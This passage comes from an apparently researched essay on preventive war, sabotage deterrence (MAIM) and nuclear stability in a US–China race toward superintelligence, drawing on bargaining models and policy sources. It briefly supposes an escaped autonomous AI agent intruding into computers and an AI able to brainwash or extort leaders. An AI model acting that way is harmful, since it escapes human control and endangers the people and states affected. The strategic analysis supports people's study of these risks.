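By contrast, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. France had supplied the research reactor, near Baghdad, for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. The strike was easy and carried little risk for Israel because Iraq had put the most important part of its nuclear programme in one place and could do little to retaliate.

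Whether the attack worked is disputed. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that it had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that it set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, yet a decade later, despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. An American inquiry after the 2003 invasion, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), likewise concluded that losing the reactor pushed Iraq towards more secretive uranium enrichment. Braut-Hegghammer's argument suggests that bombing a data centre could similarly turn a rival's commercial AI project into a hidden military one.

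### Counting the attacks

A list of cases is useful because individual cases can be picked to support almost any view. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tests statistically which conditions made this more likely. It was more likely when the two countries had previously fought a violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests differed.

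The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. If such conflict made no difference, an estimate this far from zero would occur about once in 200 times. Another team later got the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but not the judgments about which discussions were serious enough to count.

Of the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, Fuhrmann notes that only a handful took place outside a war already under way. Governments also considered other strikes and dropped them. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s. William Perry, the American defense secretary during the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, later said the United States was "prepared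 to risk a war" to stop the programme. A diplomatic deal ended that crisis.

In a 2009 version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps say that their results contradict the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Yet Fuhrmann himself says that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because they feared condemnation. The discrepancy may arise because the data combine strikes that governments only considered with those they carried out. The prospect of serious consequences might stop a government from carrying out a strike but not from planning one.

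The finding also provides little evidence about nuclear retaliation, because the study covers targets without nuclear weapons. Its data end in 2000, before Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025. Fuhrmann had thought that the number of Iranian sites made success much less likely there than in Iraq or Syria, but Iran was still attacked.

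### How far the analogy reaches

Truman's government could wait because it expected the Soviet bomb to take years. If a rival could go from rough equality to superintelligence in a few months, a government that waited for better information might lose its only chance to act.

The Soviet bomb also left the American arsenal intact. The United States could no longer attack without fear of an atomic reply, but no other state gained the power to rule it. A state that fell behind in AI might fear that a rival would gain that power and keep it permanently. In the example above, a larger expected loss makes a state act on weaker suspicion. A strike on computers might also kill few people, as the Osirak raid did, and so meet less moral resistance than a plan to bomb 70 cities.

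Everyone can recognise a nuclear test, and a government can decide in advance to act before one happens. AI improves model by model, and a government that finds each step tolerable may never decide to attack. But the lack of a clear threshold also makes it harder to know how capable a rival's AI is. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, however, considers speed itself a danger because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's model supports Kreps on transparency but gives less support to speed, since factions in a close race have a strong incentive to hide their progress.

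The threat of nuclear retaliation is a better reason to expect restraint. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to retaliate with before 1949, whereas the United States and China can now both retaliate against a nuclear attack. Still, the threat of retaliation has not ruled out every attack. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, after China had the bomb, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, though they missed.

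None of this supports a confident estimate that preventive war over AI is unlikely. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China over their first bombs, but even if the chance of war had been 50 percent each time, the chance of avoiding it both times would have been one in four. Smaller powers provide more cases, but few of those attackers were trying to avoid permanent subjection, and some of the cases that ended peacefully came close to an attack. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta, and India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the strike could well have led to war with Pakistan.

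## Mutual threats to sabotage AI projects

Israel could bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor because Iraq had little means of hitting back. The United States and China can each sabotage the other's AI projects, so either could threaten to do so. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that such threats could keep the peace. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

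### How the threat would work

A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger them. Other states would therefore disable a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try.

A state could escalate from spying and covertly spoiling the training of a rival's model to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, explains that the milder steps serve partly to warn the rival that it has gone too far and that worse may follow. The two sides would also discuss in advance what would provoke each step, and over some years agreed inspections might replace much of the spying and sabotage.

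Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping an AI project before anyone can use the result. The saboteur can therefore stay anonymous, because a developer that expects to lose its project has less reason to start, even without knowing who would sabotage it.

Bargaining theory shows why the proposal is attractive. In Powell's account, the declining side attacks because nobody can hold the rising side to its promises later. If B could reliably disable A's project and knew when to do it, B could enforce a promise by A not to build superintelligence, and would not need a war now to prevent a shift in power. Hendrycks and Khoja think the means to disable a project exist. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply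 of the best chips for months or years.

### What a rival cannot see

Outsiders can see little of an AI project beyond what satellites show of its data centres. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that progress in AI is held in datasets, private code and closed computing clusters. Companies do most of the leading work and may not work to the same timetable as their government, so even a government's honest assurance could be wrong.

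Inspection is difficult too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the same collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need to see both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify.

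The threat of sabotage gives developers more reason to mislead their rivals. A project far from superintelligence is hardly worth attacking, and one that has succeeded may be able to defend itself, so a project is most at risk when it is close to success. A developer at that stage would like to look slow, while a state that fears an attack might claim to have hidden backups or to have finished already. The same state wants to look strong when it bargains over territory or trade. Rivals that know about these incentives can't learn much from each other's claims.

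Some capabilities also lose their value once a state proves that it has them. A state that demonstrated a way into its rival's military networks would help the rival close it. Japan had the same problem in 1904, because revealing its plan of attack would have helped Russia counter it.

### A dispute that no mediator can settle safely

Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $15. Each has a 50 percent chance of having secretly built an AI system that would help it in a war, and neither knows whether the other has one. If both or neither have one, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one side has one, that side has a 90 percent chance of winning.

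A side with the system puts its own chance at 70 percent, the average of 90 and 50. If both have it, their estimates add up to 140 percent, even though each reasoned correctly from what it knew. Each values war at $55, so satisfying both would take $110, and there is only $100 to split. If each had known that the other also had the system, each would have valued war at only $35, and any split giving both sides more than that would have been better than fighting.

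The example also shows why, as Baliga and Sjöström report, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace here, even with a binding treaty. Suppose a mediator asks each side privately whether it has the system and always finds a peaceful split. Each side will give whichever answer brings it more on average, so it will answer truthfully only if both answers bring the same amount. That amount must be at least $55, because otherwise a side with the system would rather fight. The same is true of the other side, so the mediator would need at least $110 but has only $100.

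The mediator can do better by letting some disputes end in war. Suppose a side gets $72 if it alone claims to have the system. If both claim it, they fight four times out of five and otherwise split the money evenly. If neither does, they also split it evenly. A side without the system can then expect $39 whether it lies or tells the truth, because lying risks a war it would probably lose. A side with the system can expect $55, which is just enough to keep it negotiating. The overall risk of war is 20 percent, and with these numbers no procedure can reduce it further.

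The treaty also has to be binding. If a side has the system and learns that its opponent doesn't, it could get $75 by fighting, which is more than the $72 it was promised.

If a war would cost each side $20 or more, even a side with the system would accept half, so the problem disappears. Secret AI capabilities are therefore less likely to cause a deliberate all-out war between nuclear powers than to cause a less destructive attack, such as sabotage. The victim's response, however, may be more destructive.

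### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would stop a rival. They argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, that a state that gives up its project under threat loses the same thing it would lose if the sabotage succeeded.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth $100 to A and an attempt costs $10. If sabotage only ends the project, A should try unless the sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to work. If being sabotaged would cost A another $100, say because the conflict spread, a chance of more than 45 percent would be enough to deter it. So when the prize is large, the mildest threats may deter only if they are nearly certain to succeed. The most severe threats can deter at much lower odds, but are also the most likely to start a war.

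Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop, because the rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down. They add that if it did so while rejecting talks and inspections, other states would have ample evidence of its belligerent intentions. The first point is fair, but the second is overstated, because a state that only feared sabotage would also protect its data centres and might well refuse inspections that could expose their weaknesses.

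The RAND critics also doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry through the period when it is vulnerable.

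How much this matters depends on how long the period lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would last months to years according to most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if this one proved too late.

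Mazarr and his colleagues see no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed willing to test the limit. AI is a harder case, because the threatening government might not know that the threshold had been crossed. A government knows when its power grid has gone down, even if its enemies aren't sure how it will respond, but a recursion could begin inside a company's computers without its knowledge.

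The RAND critics expect each side to watch the other's AI work with near-paranoia, because the critical moment would be so hard to recognise. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Debs and Monteiro's model gives this worry some support, since poor detection in the model leads to strikes on states with no weapons programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these objections blame MAIM for dangers that superintelligence would create anyway. Governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks even without a published doctrine. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the motive for an attack would exist without MAIM. It is harder to say whether agreed steps and regular talks would make states more patient, or whether a declared policy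 of sabotage would make unexplained failures in data centres look like attacks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also offers little against progress that doesn't depend on any particular data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms and hardware, and that it is hard to see how sabotage would stop these improvements. A state whose data centre burned down could start again later with better methods, and might need fewer chips.

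### Making AI projects harder to destroy

RAND's alternative is to make sabotage less worthwhile. Under the rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, the AI industry would be able to absorb an attack, which would give a rival less reason to try one. The strategy would also make second place in the race to AGI less dangerous. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

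Mazarr has a similar plan. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, improve its intelligence about Chinese progress, and spread out, hide and protect its own facilities. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes remaining possible.

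The two camps therefore disagree about whether to harden data centres. Mazarr favours it, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state that still wanted to threaten them could do so only with missiles.

Much of this disagreement depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps. He thinks AI will advance much faster in some fields than in others, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear. There would then be no single moment when a state could gain absolute dominance, so a state could safely leave its rival's data centres standing. If superintelligence instead brought a decisive strategic advantage within months, hardening would protect the project that the rival feared most. Unless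 the rival had good defences of its own, it would have to submit or launch a much larger attack. Mazarr concedes that beliefs matter at least as much as the facts, and that leaders who expected a sudden advantage might be tempted to act even if they were wrong.

### Whether it helps to know more

Kreps's case for a faster and more transparent race starts from Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, and its rival arms in response because it can't tell that the purpose is defensive. She sees this pattern in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, and thinks a long, opaque approach to AGI would allow similar mistakes.

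She also hopes AGI would help governments simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or a new military doctrine might look to the other side. If rivals' systems produced roughly the same forecasts, their leaders would at least be arguing from similar estimates of the risks.

Her argument depends on moderate openness, enough for rivals to see test results and the scale of training but not the code. Public evaluations, hardware audits and records of energy use could provide it. She admits that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive might be at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would leave little time to build up openness gradually.

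Rendall and colleagues share the opposite fear, that clear information would alarm a rival. Brundage similarly warns that a government might feel it had to strike first if it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of information. In the $100 example above, the two sides would have made a deal if they had known each other's present strength, and Kreps's argument fits that case well. In Powell's model neither side has a secret, and the declining side attacks because it foresees its decline. Openness about a close and steady race would probably calm both governments, but proof that one was about to leap ahead could alarm them. The most useful kind of openness would let a state show that it was keeping a particular promise, such as not running an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections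 of data centres and ways to verify where chips are, but describe this work as early.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks have dealt mostly with accidents. In 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally suspects a trap when the United States proposes to limit a technology. The suspicion is understandable, since a country trying to preserve its lead might make the same proposal as one that was sincerely afraid. The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

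Alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually capable at cyberattacks, revived the idea of an emergency channel in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

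VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested cases in which an autonomous AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

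A channel like this could prevent some wars that neither side wants. If each government prefers peace but fears that the other is about to strike, even talk that binds neither side can help, as Baliga and Sjöström note, though it can't generally remove the danger without a binding treaty. A prompt warning that an escaped AI agent caused an intrusion might stop the victim from treating the intrusion as the start of a sabotage campaign. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same warning, and the announcement doesn't oblige either side to reveal how capable its unreleased models are.

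The plans have since become slightly more specific. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would bring the dialogue closer to the question of hidden capabilities, although a government can explain how it tests a model without sharing the results.

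Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, that Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, and that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November.

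## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

The United States and China both have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, who used to work on technology and national security at the White House, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence depends on this ability. If AI took it away from one country, the other could attack without fearing nuclear retaliation, or use the threat of attack to dictate terms.

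### Why a small arsenal protects its owner

In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon agrees with the strategist Thomas Schelling that the explosive power of nuclear weapons mattered less than a state's new ability to use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a state like that would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to deter even an attacker with drone swarms and an economy transformed by AI, because the attacker's cities would still be exposed.

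Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction rather than a wrestling match. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a side that is losing on the battlefield may still prevail if it cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state's own territory much better than they protect its distant friends. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian strike. They think a state that led in AI might start and win more proxy wars even if its rivals' arsenals stayed intact.

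### When it pays to strike first

Suppose again that A's chance of winning a war is p and that war destroys a fraction d of the prize. Attacking first raises a side's chance of victory by f, and being attacked lowers it by f. As a share of the prize, A can then get (p + f)(1 − d) by striking first and B can get (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Neither will hold back for less. Together they need (1 + 2f)(1 − d), which is more than the whole prize whenever

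2f(1 − d) > d

No peaceful division is then stable. If f is 0.2 and the sides are otherwise equal, each wins 70 percent of the time when it attacks and 30 percent when it is attacked. A war that destroyed a fifth of a $100 prize would be worth $56 to whoever started it. To keep the peace, each side would have to receive at least $56, or $112 in total, which is more than the whole prize. If the war destroyed 30 percent, starting it would be worth only $49, and an even split would hold. An even split becomes stable when war would destroy about 29 percent of the prize.

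Powell shows that this is the preventive-war problem in another form. A side that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent just as a rival's progress in AI would.

Fearon's two gunslingers, neither of whom can trust the other not to shoot him in the back, are in this position. A dead man can't retaliate, so the number of years they might otherwise have lived side by side makes no difference. In Powell's model, patience even makes the problem worse, because the survivor keeps the prize in every later year.

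Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after being attacked. In the formula, it deters attack mainly by raising d, the share of the prize that war destroys. Even if f were 0.5, meaning that the first of two equal sides to attack would certainly win, neither would attack if war destroyed more than half the prize. An AI system that could disarm a rival would therefore be dangerous in two ways, since it would raise f and lower the damage the attacker expected.

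The more an attacker would lose if a first strike failed, the surer he must be that it will work before striking is worthwhile. Suppose two rulers share a $100 prize equally. If one strikes first and succeeds, he wins the whole prize. If the strike fails, both rulers lose the prize and everything else they have, worth another $900 each. Striking beats peace only if it is more than 95 percent likely to work. If failure cost the attacker only his share of the prize, the strike would need to be more than 50 percent likely to work.

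### What would have to go right

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons, or stop nearly all of those the rival launched. It might also try to cut the rival's commanders off from their weapons, but Fearon thinks this would only gain time. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

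His first reason for doubting that AI could do this is the complexity of the task. The attacker would have to hit submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent likely to work, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent. To bring the total up to 95 percent, each step would have to work about 99.995 percent of the time. (A real plan would contain some redundancy, but one wrong assumption could also make many steps fail together.)

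Nobody could run a realistic test of a disarming strike. Fearon contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which is also complex but can be tested. An AI system could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on unchecked assumptions, and it would be hard to tell a better forecast from a badly misleading one. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining readings from so many sensors into one reliable picture may be beyond any computer. The lack of realistic testing seems to be Fearon's strongest objection, because a ruler who needs 95 percent confidence has no good way to get it.

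The defender could also make a disarming strike harder. It could build decoys, or put missile submarines in large lakes where enemy vessels cannot follow. It could disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. A general could choose a plan by tossing coins in private, so that an AI system could not predict the choice. To get past missile defences, a state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons by other means. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into well-guarded countries and suggests that small nuclear devices could be smuggled in the same way. Russia, worried about American missile defence, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances on its own.

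Goldstein and Salib add that the simplicity of nuclear weapons helps protect them. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can run on technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s. An AI system cannot directly hack a weapon that isn't on a network, though it might attack the systems that carry launch orders.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems. He also objects to assuming that AI could do anything physics allows. He argues that no countermeasure would work against such a system, and that racing to build one would make little sense because people couldn't trust even their own government with it.

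Some of Fearon's countermeasures would create new dangers. A bomb hidden in a rival's port ensures that a state can retaliate, but the state could also detonate it without warning, which makes it an excellent first-strike weapon. In the formula, a state that hid such bombs would raise f while trying to keep d high. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could increase risks as well as bring high costs.

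### The case that AI could do it

Pimpale (2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*) argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the target country can add missiles to retaliate with more cheaply than the attacker can add interceptors to stop them. AI could reverse this by automating the design and engineering work that makes military hardware expensive. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut hardware costs about tenfold for a country with a large lead in AI, while its rival still paid the old prices.

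With that advantage, the leader could build several huge projects at once. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites might find stationary ones within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived the attack. More accurate warheads could be much smaller, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the moral objection to it.

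A tenfold saving would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's example of a reversal has interceptors at $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving looks difficult given his figures for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to 70 percent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI eliminated all of that spending, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold saving, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale's partial answer is that much of the price of components also comes from intellectual work. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

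But a much richer attacker might not need cheaper weapons than its rival. If a missile and an interceptor cost the same, the side with the larger budget could buy more. Fearon's point that ideas have to pass through procurement and production also applies to the defender, which would need time to build its decoys and new submarines.

Others expect AI to bring larger advances. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which the American government automates military research and moves years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose argument Goldstein and Salib discuss, thinks superintelligence could use better sensors to find a rival's weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib consider this possible but far from obvious, since seawater limits how far the sound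 of a submarine's engine carries, no matter how intelligent the system trying to detect it.

A reliable disarming strike against the United States, Russia or China looks unlikely unless one side has a very large lead for several years. A state with a few dozen weapons and no submarines would be much easier to disarm. Large projects would be hard to hide. A rival that saw tens of thousands of interceptors go into orbit would have time to respond, but it would also have a motive for preventive war.

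### What leaders believe

Even if a disarming strike would fail, a leader might start a war because he thinks it would succeed, or thinks his rival believes it would. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect of AGI than on how close it is or what it could do. Brundage fears that a state might strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. He points out that the Cold War rivals had a long time to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to get used to talking to each other, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months.

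Fearon doubts that such beliefs would lead to a planned attack in peacetime. A leader would know that nobody had tried anything similar, and would rarely see a political gain worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

In a crisis, a ruler can have reason to strike first at odds he would otherwise reject. Suppose that in the earlier example each ruler thinks a first strike by either side would be 80 percent likely to work. In quiet times neither would launch one, because an attacker needs more than 95 percent. Then one begins to suspect that the other is about to attack. If he would lose only his share of the prize in a successful attack, he does better to strike first once he puts the chance of an attack above about 65 percent. If being disarmed would also cost him $300 through permanent subjection, that threshold falls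 to about 32 percent. His rival can reason the same way, and the 80 percent might be only an adviser's guess.

Both rulers in this example would prefer peace if they were sure the other would wait, so talking ought to help. In his 1995 article, Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reassure each other if coordination were the only problem. But he also recognised that a state with a large enough first-strike advantage would be tempted to attack even a peaceful rival. In a crisis, both sides may be unsure which situation they are in, and a ruler preparing an attack would offer the same assurances as one who only feared being attacked.

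Fear could also change how states control their weapons. Pimpale expects them to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme measures. A president who feared assassination by drone might give more officers the authority to launch. A government might install a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might threaten to wreck the climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own land, which no missile defence could stop.

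Each of these measures makes a deliberate first strike less attractive but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. RAND's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) makes a similar point. It describes AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and gives more weight to the danger that AI would encourage people to take potentially apocalyptic risks.

### Fewer wars, but worse ones

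The threat of retaliation makes war less likely but far more destructive if it happens. Suppose that without this threat, two factions would have a 20 percent chance of fighting a war that would destroy 5 percent of the future's value. With it, the chance of war falls to 2 percent, but the war would destroy 60 percent. The expected loss is 1 percent in the first case and 1.2 percent in the second, so deterrence would prevent nine wars out of ten and still make the future slightly worse on average. These numbers are invented, and the share of the future's value that a nuclear war would destroy is very uncertain. If it were 30 percent, the expected loss with deterrence would be only 0.6 percent, and deterrence would be clearly better.

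Each ruler has good reason to keep a nuclear arsenal that protects him from conquest, even if it raises the expected loss to everyone else. A disarming strike that almost succeeded could be the worst outcome of all. One that fully succeeded might do less damage to the long-run future than decades of nuclear risk, but it would leave the attacker in charge of everyone.

### Factions without nuclear weapons

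AI companies and most states have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon limits his conclusions to countries that can threaten nuclear retaliation. He expects AI to make conventional armies better at taking territory from non-nuclear opponents, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Attacking a company could do even less damage than a conventional war. If the attack would destroy only 5 percent of what was at stake, the first-strike condition would hold whenever f exceeded about 0.026.

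The company's home state might protect it from foreign attack, though a government that would risk nuclear war for its own territory might not do so for a data centre abroad. The state's protection also doesn't defend the company against the state itself. Mueller notes that his analysis of attacks on AI projects could also apply to companies attacking their commercial rivals. A company attacked by a rival would also have to depend on ordinary police and courts, or on its own defences.

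A company might look for another way to threaten retaliation, which bears on Fearon's larger worry. He thinks AI is more likely to spread weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups than to overturn deterrence between great powers. If AI let anyone design, build and release a deadly contagious disease, he argues, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Such weapons have so far been hard to produce and deliver in quantity, but a disease that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty. He also expects AI to help small groups run propaganda campaigns that destroy trust, leaving societies less able to deal with any of these dangers.

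States have some reasons not to use biological weapons, including fear of retaliation and the risk of infecting their own people. A company has no population to protect, and its staff and computers may be spread over several countries, so an enemy would have trouble finding anything to threaten in return. An attack of uncertain origin might also lead one nuclear state to blame another. Fearon hopes that the United States and China will cooperate to keep biological weapons out of private hands, as the superpowers did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but he expects monitoring to be much harder because the research that could produce them also has enormous medical benefits.

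Brundage assumes for simplicity that companies will generally cooperate with their governments, and says that other kinds of crisis could arise if they don't. An unarmed company that had fallen out with its government would have to rely on stronger factions' promises to leave it alone.

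## A leader that promises restraint

Stronger factions also have reason to want others to believe such promises. If rivals expect a leader to crush them once it has superintelligence, they may attack while they still can, and the leader would suffer in that war too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The paper doesn't claim that this is the best way to prevent a war, only that it is worth comparing with the alternatives.

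### Signals that an aggressive leader would copy

In the model, the leader is either restrained and would gain nothing by crushing its rival, or aggressive and would gain a lot. Only the leader knows which it is. The leader first sends a signal, which may require it to sacrifice something. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

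Suppose a war would cost each side $30. If the leader uses its advantage, the rival loses $100 and an aggressive leader gains $100. If the leader leaves the rival alone, neither gains or loses anything. The rival will wait only if it thinks the chance that the leader will use its advantage is 30 percent or less, because above that, waiting would cost it more on average than a war. So if the rival thinks the leader is equally likely to be aggressive or restrained, and learns nothing from the signal, it attacks.

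*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. A sender bears sunk costs now and instalment costs later, whatever it does. If a state builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A sender that ties its hands bears a cost later, but only if it breaks its word, as when a government makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to abandon. A sender that uses reducible costs bears them now but can recover them by keeping its word, like a deposit.

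Sunk costs don't help distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. Suppose a restrained leader publicly throws away $20 to show good faith and avoid a war that would cost it $30. An aggressive leader would do the same, because it would avoid the war and then gain $100, ending up $80 ahead. A larger sum wouldn't help, because the aggressive leader would spend up to $130, while the restrained one would accept war rather than spend more than $30. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. An expensive signal can be informative when a state threatens war, because a state that doesn't want to fight has less reason to pay for it, but when a leader promises restraint, the one with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being believed.

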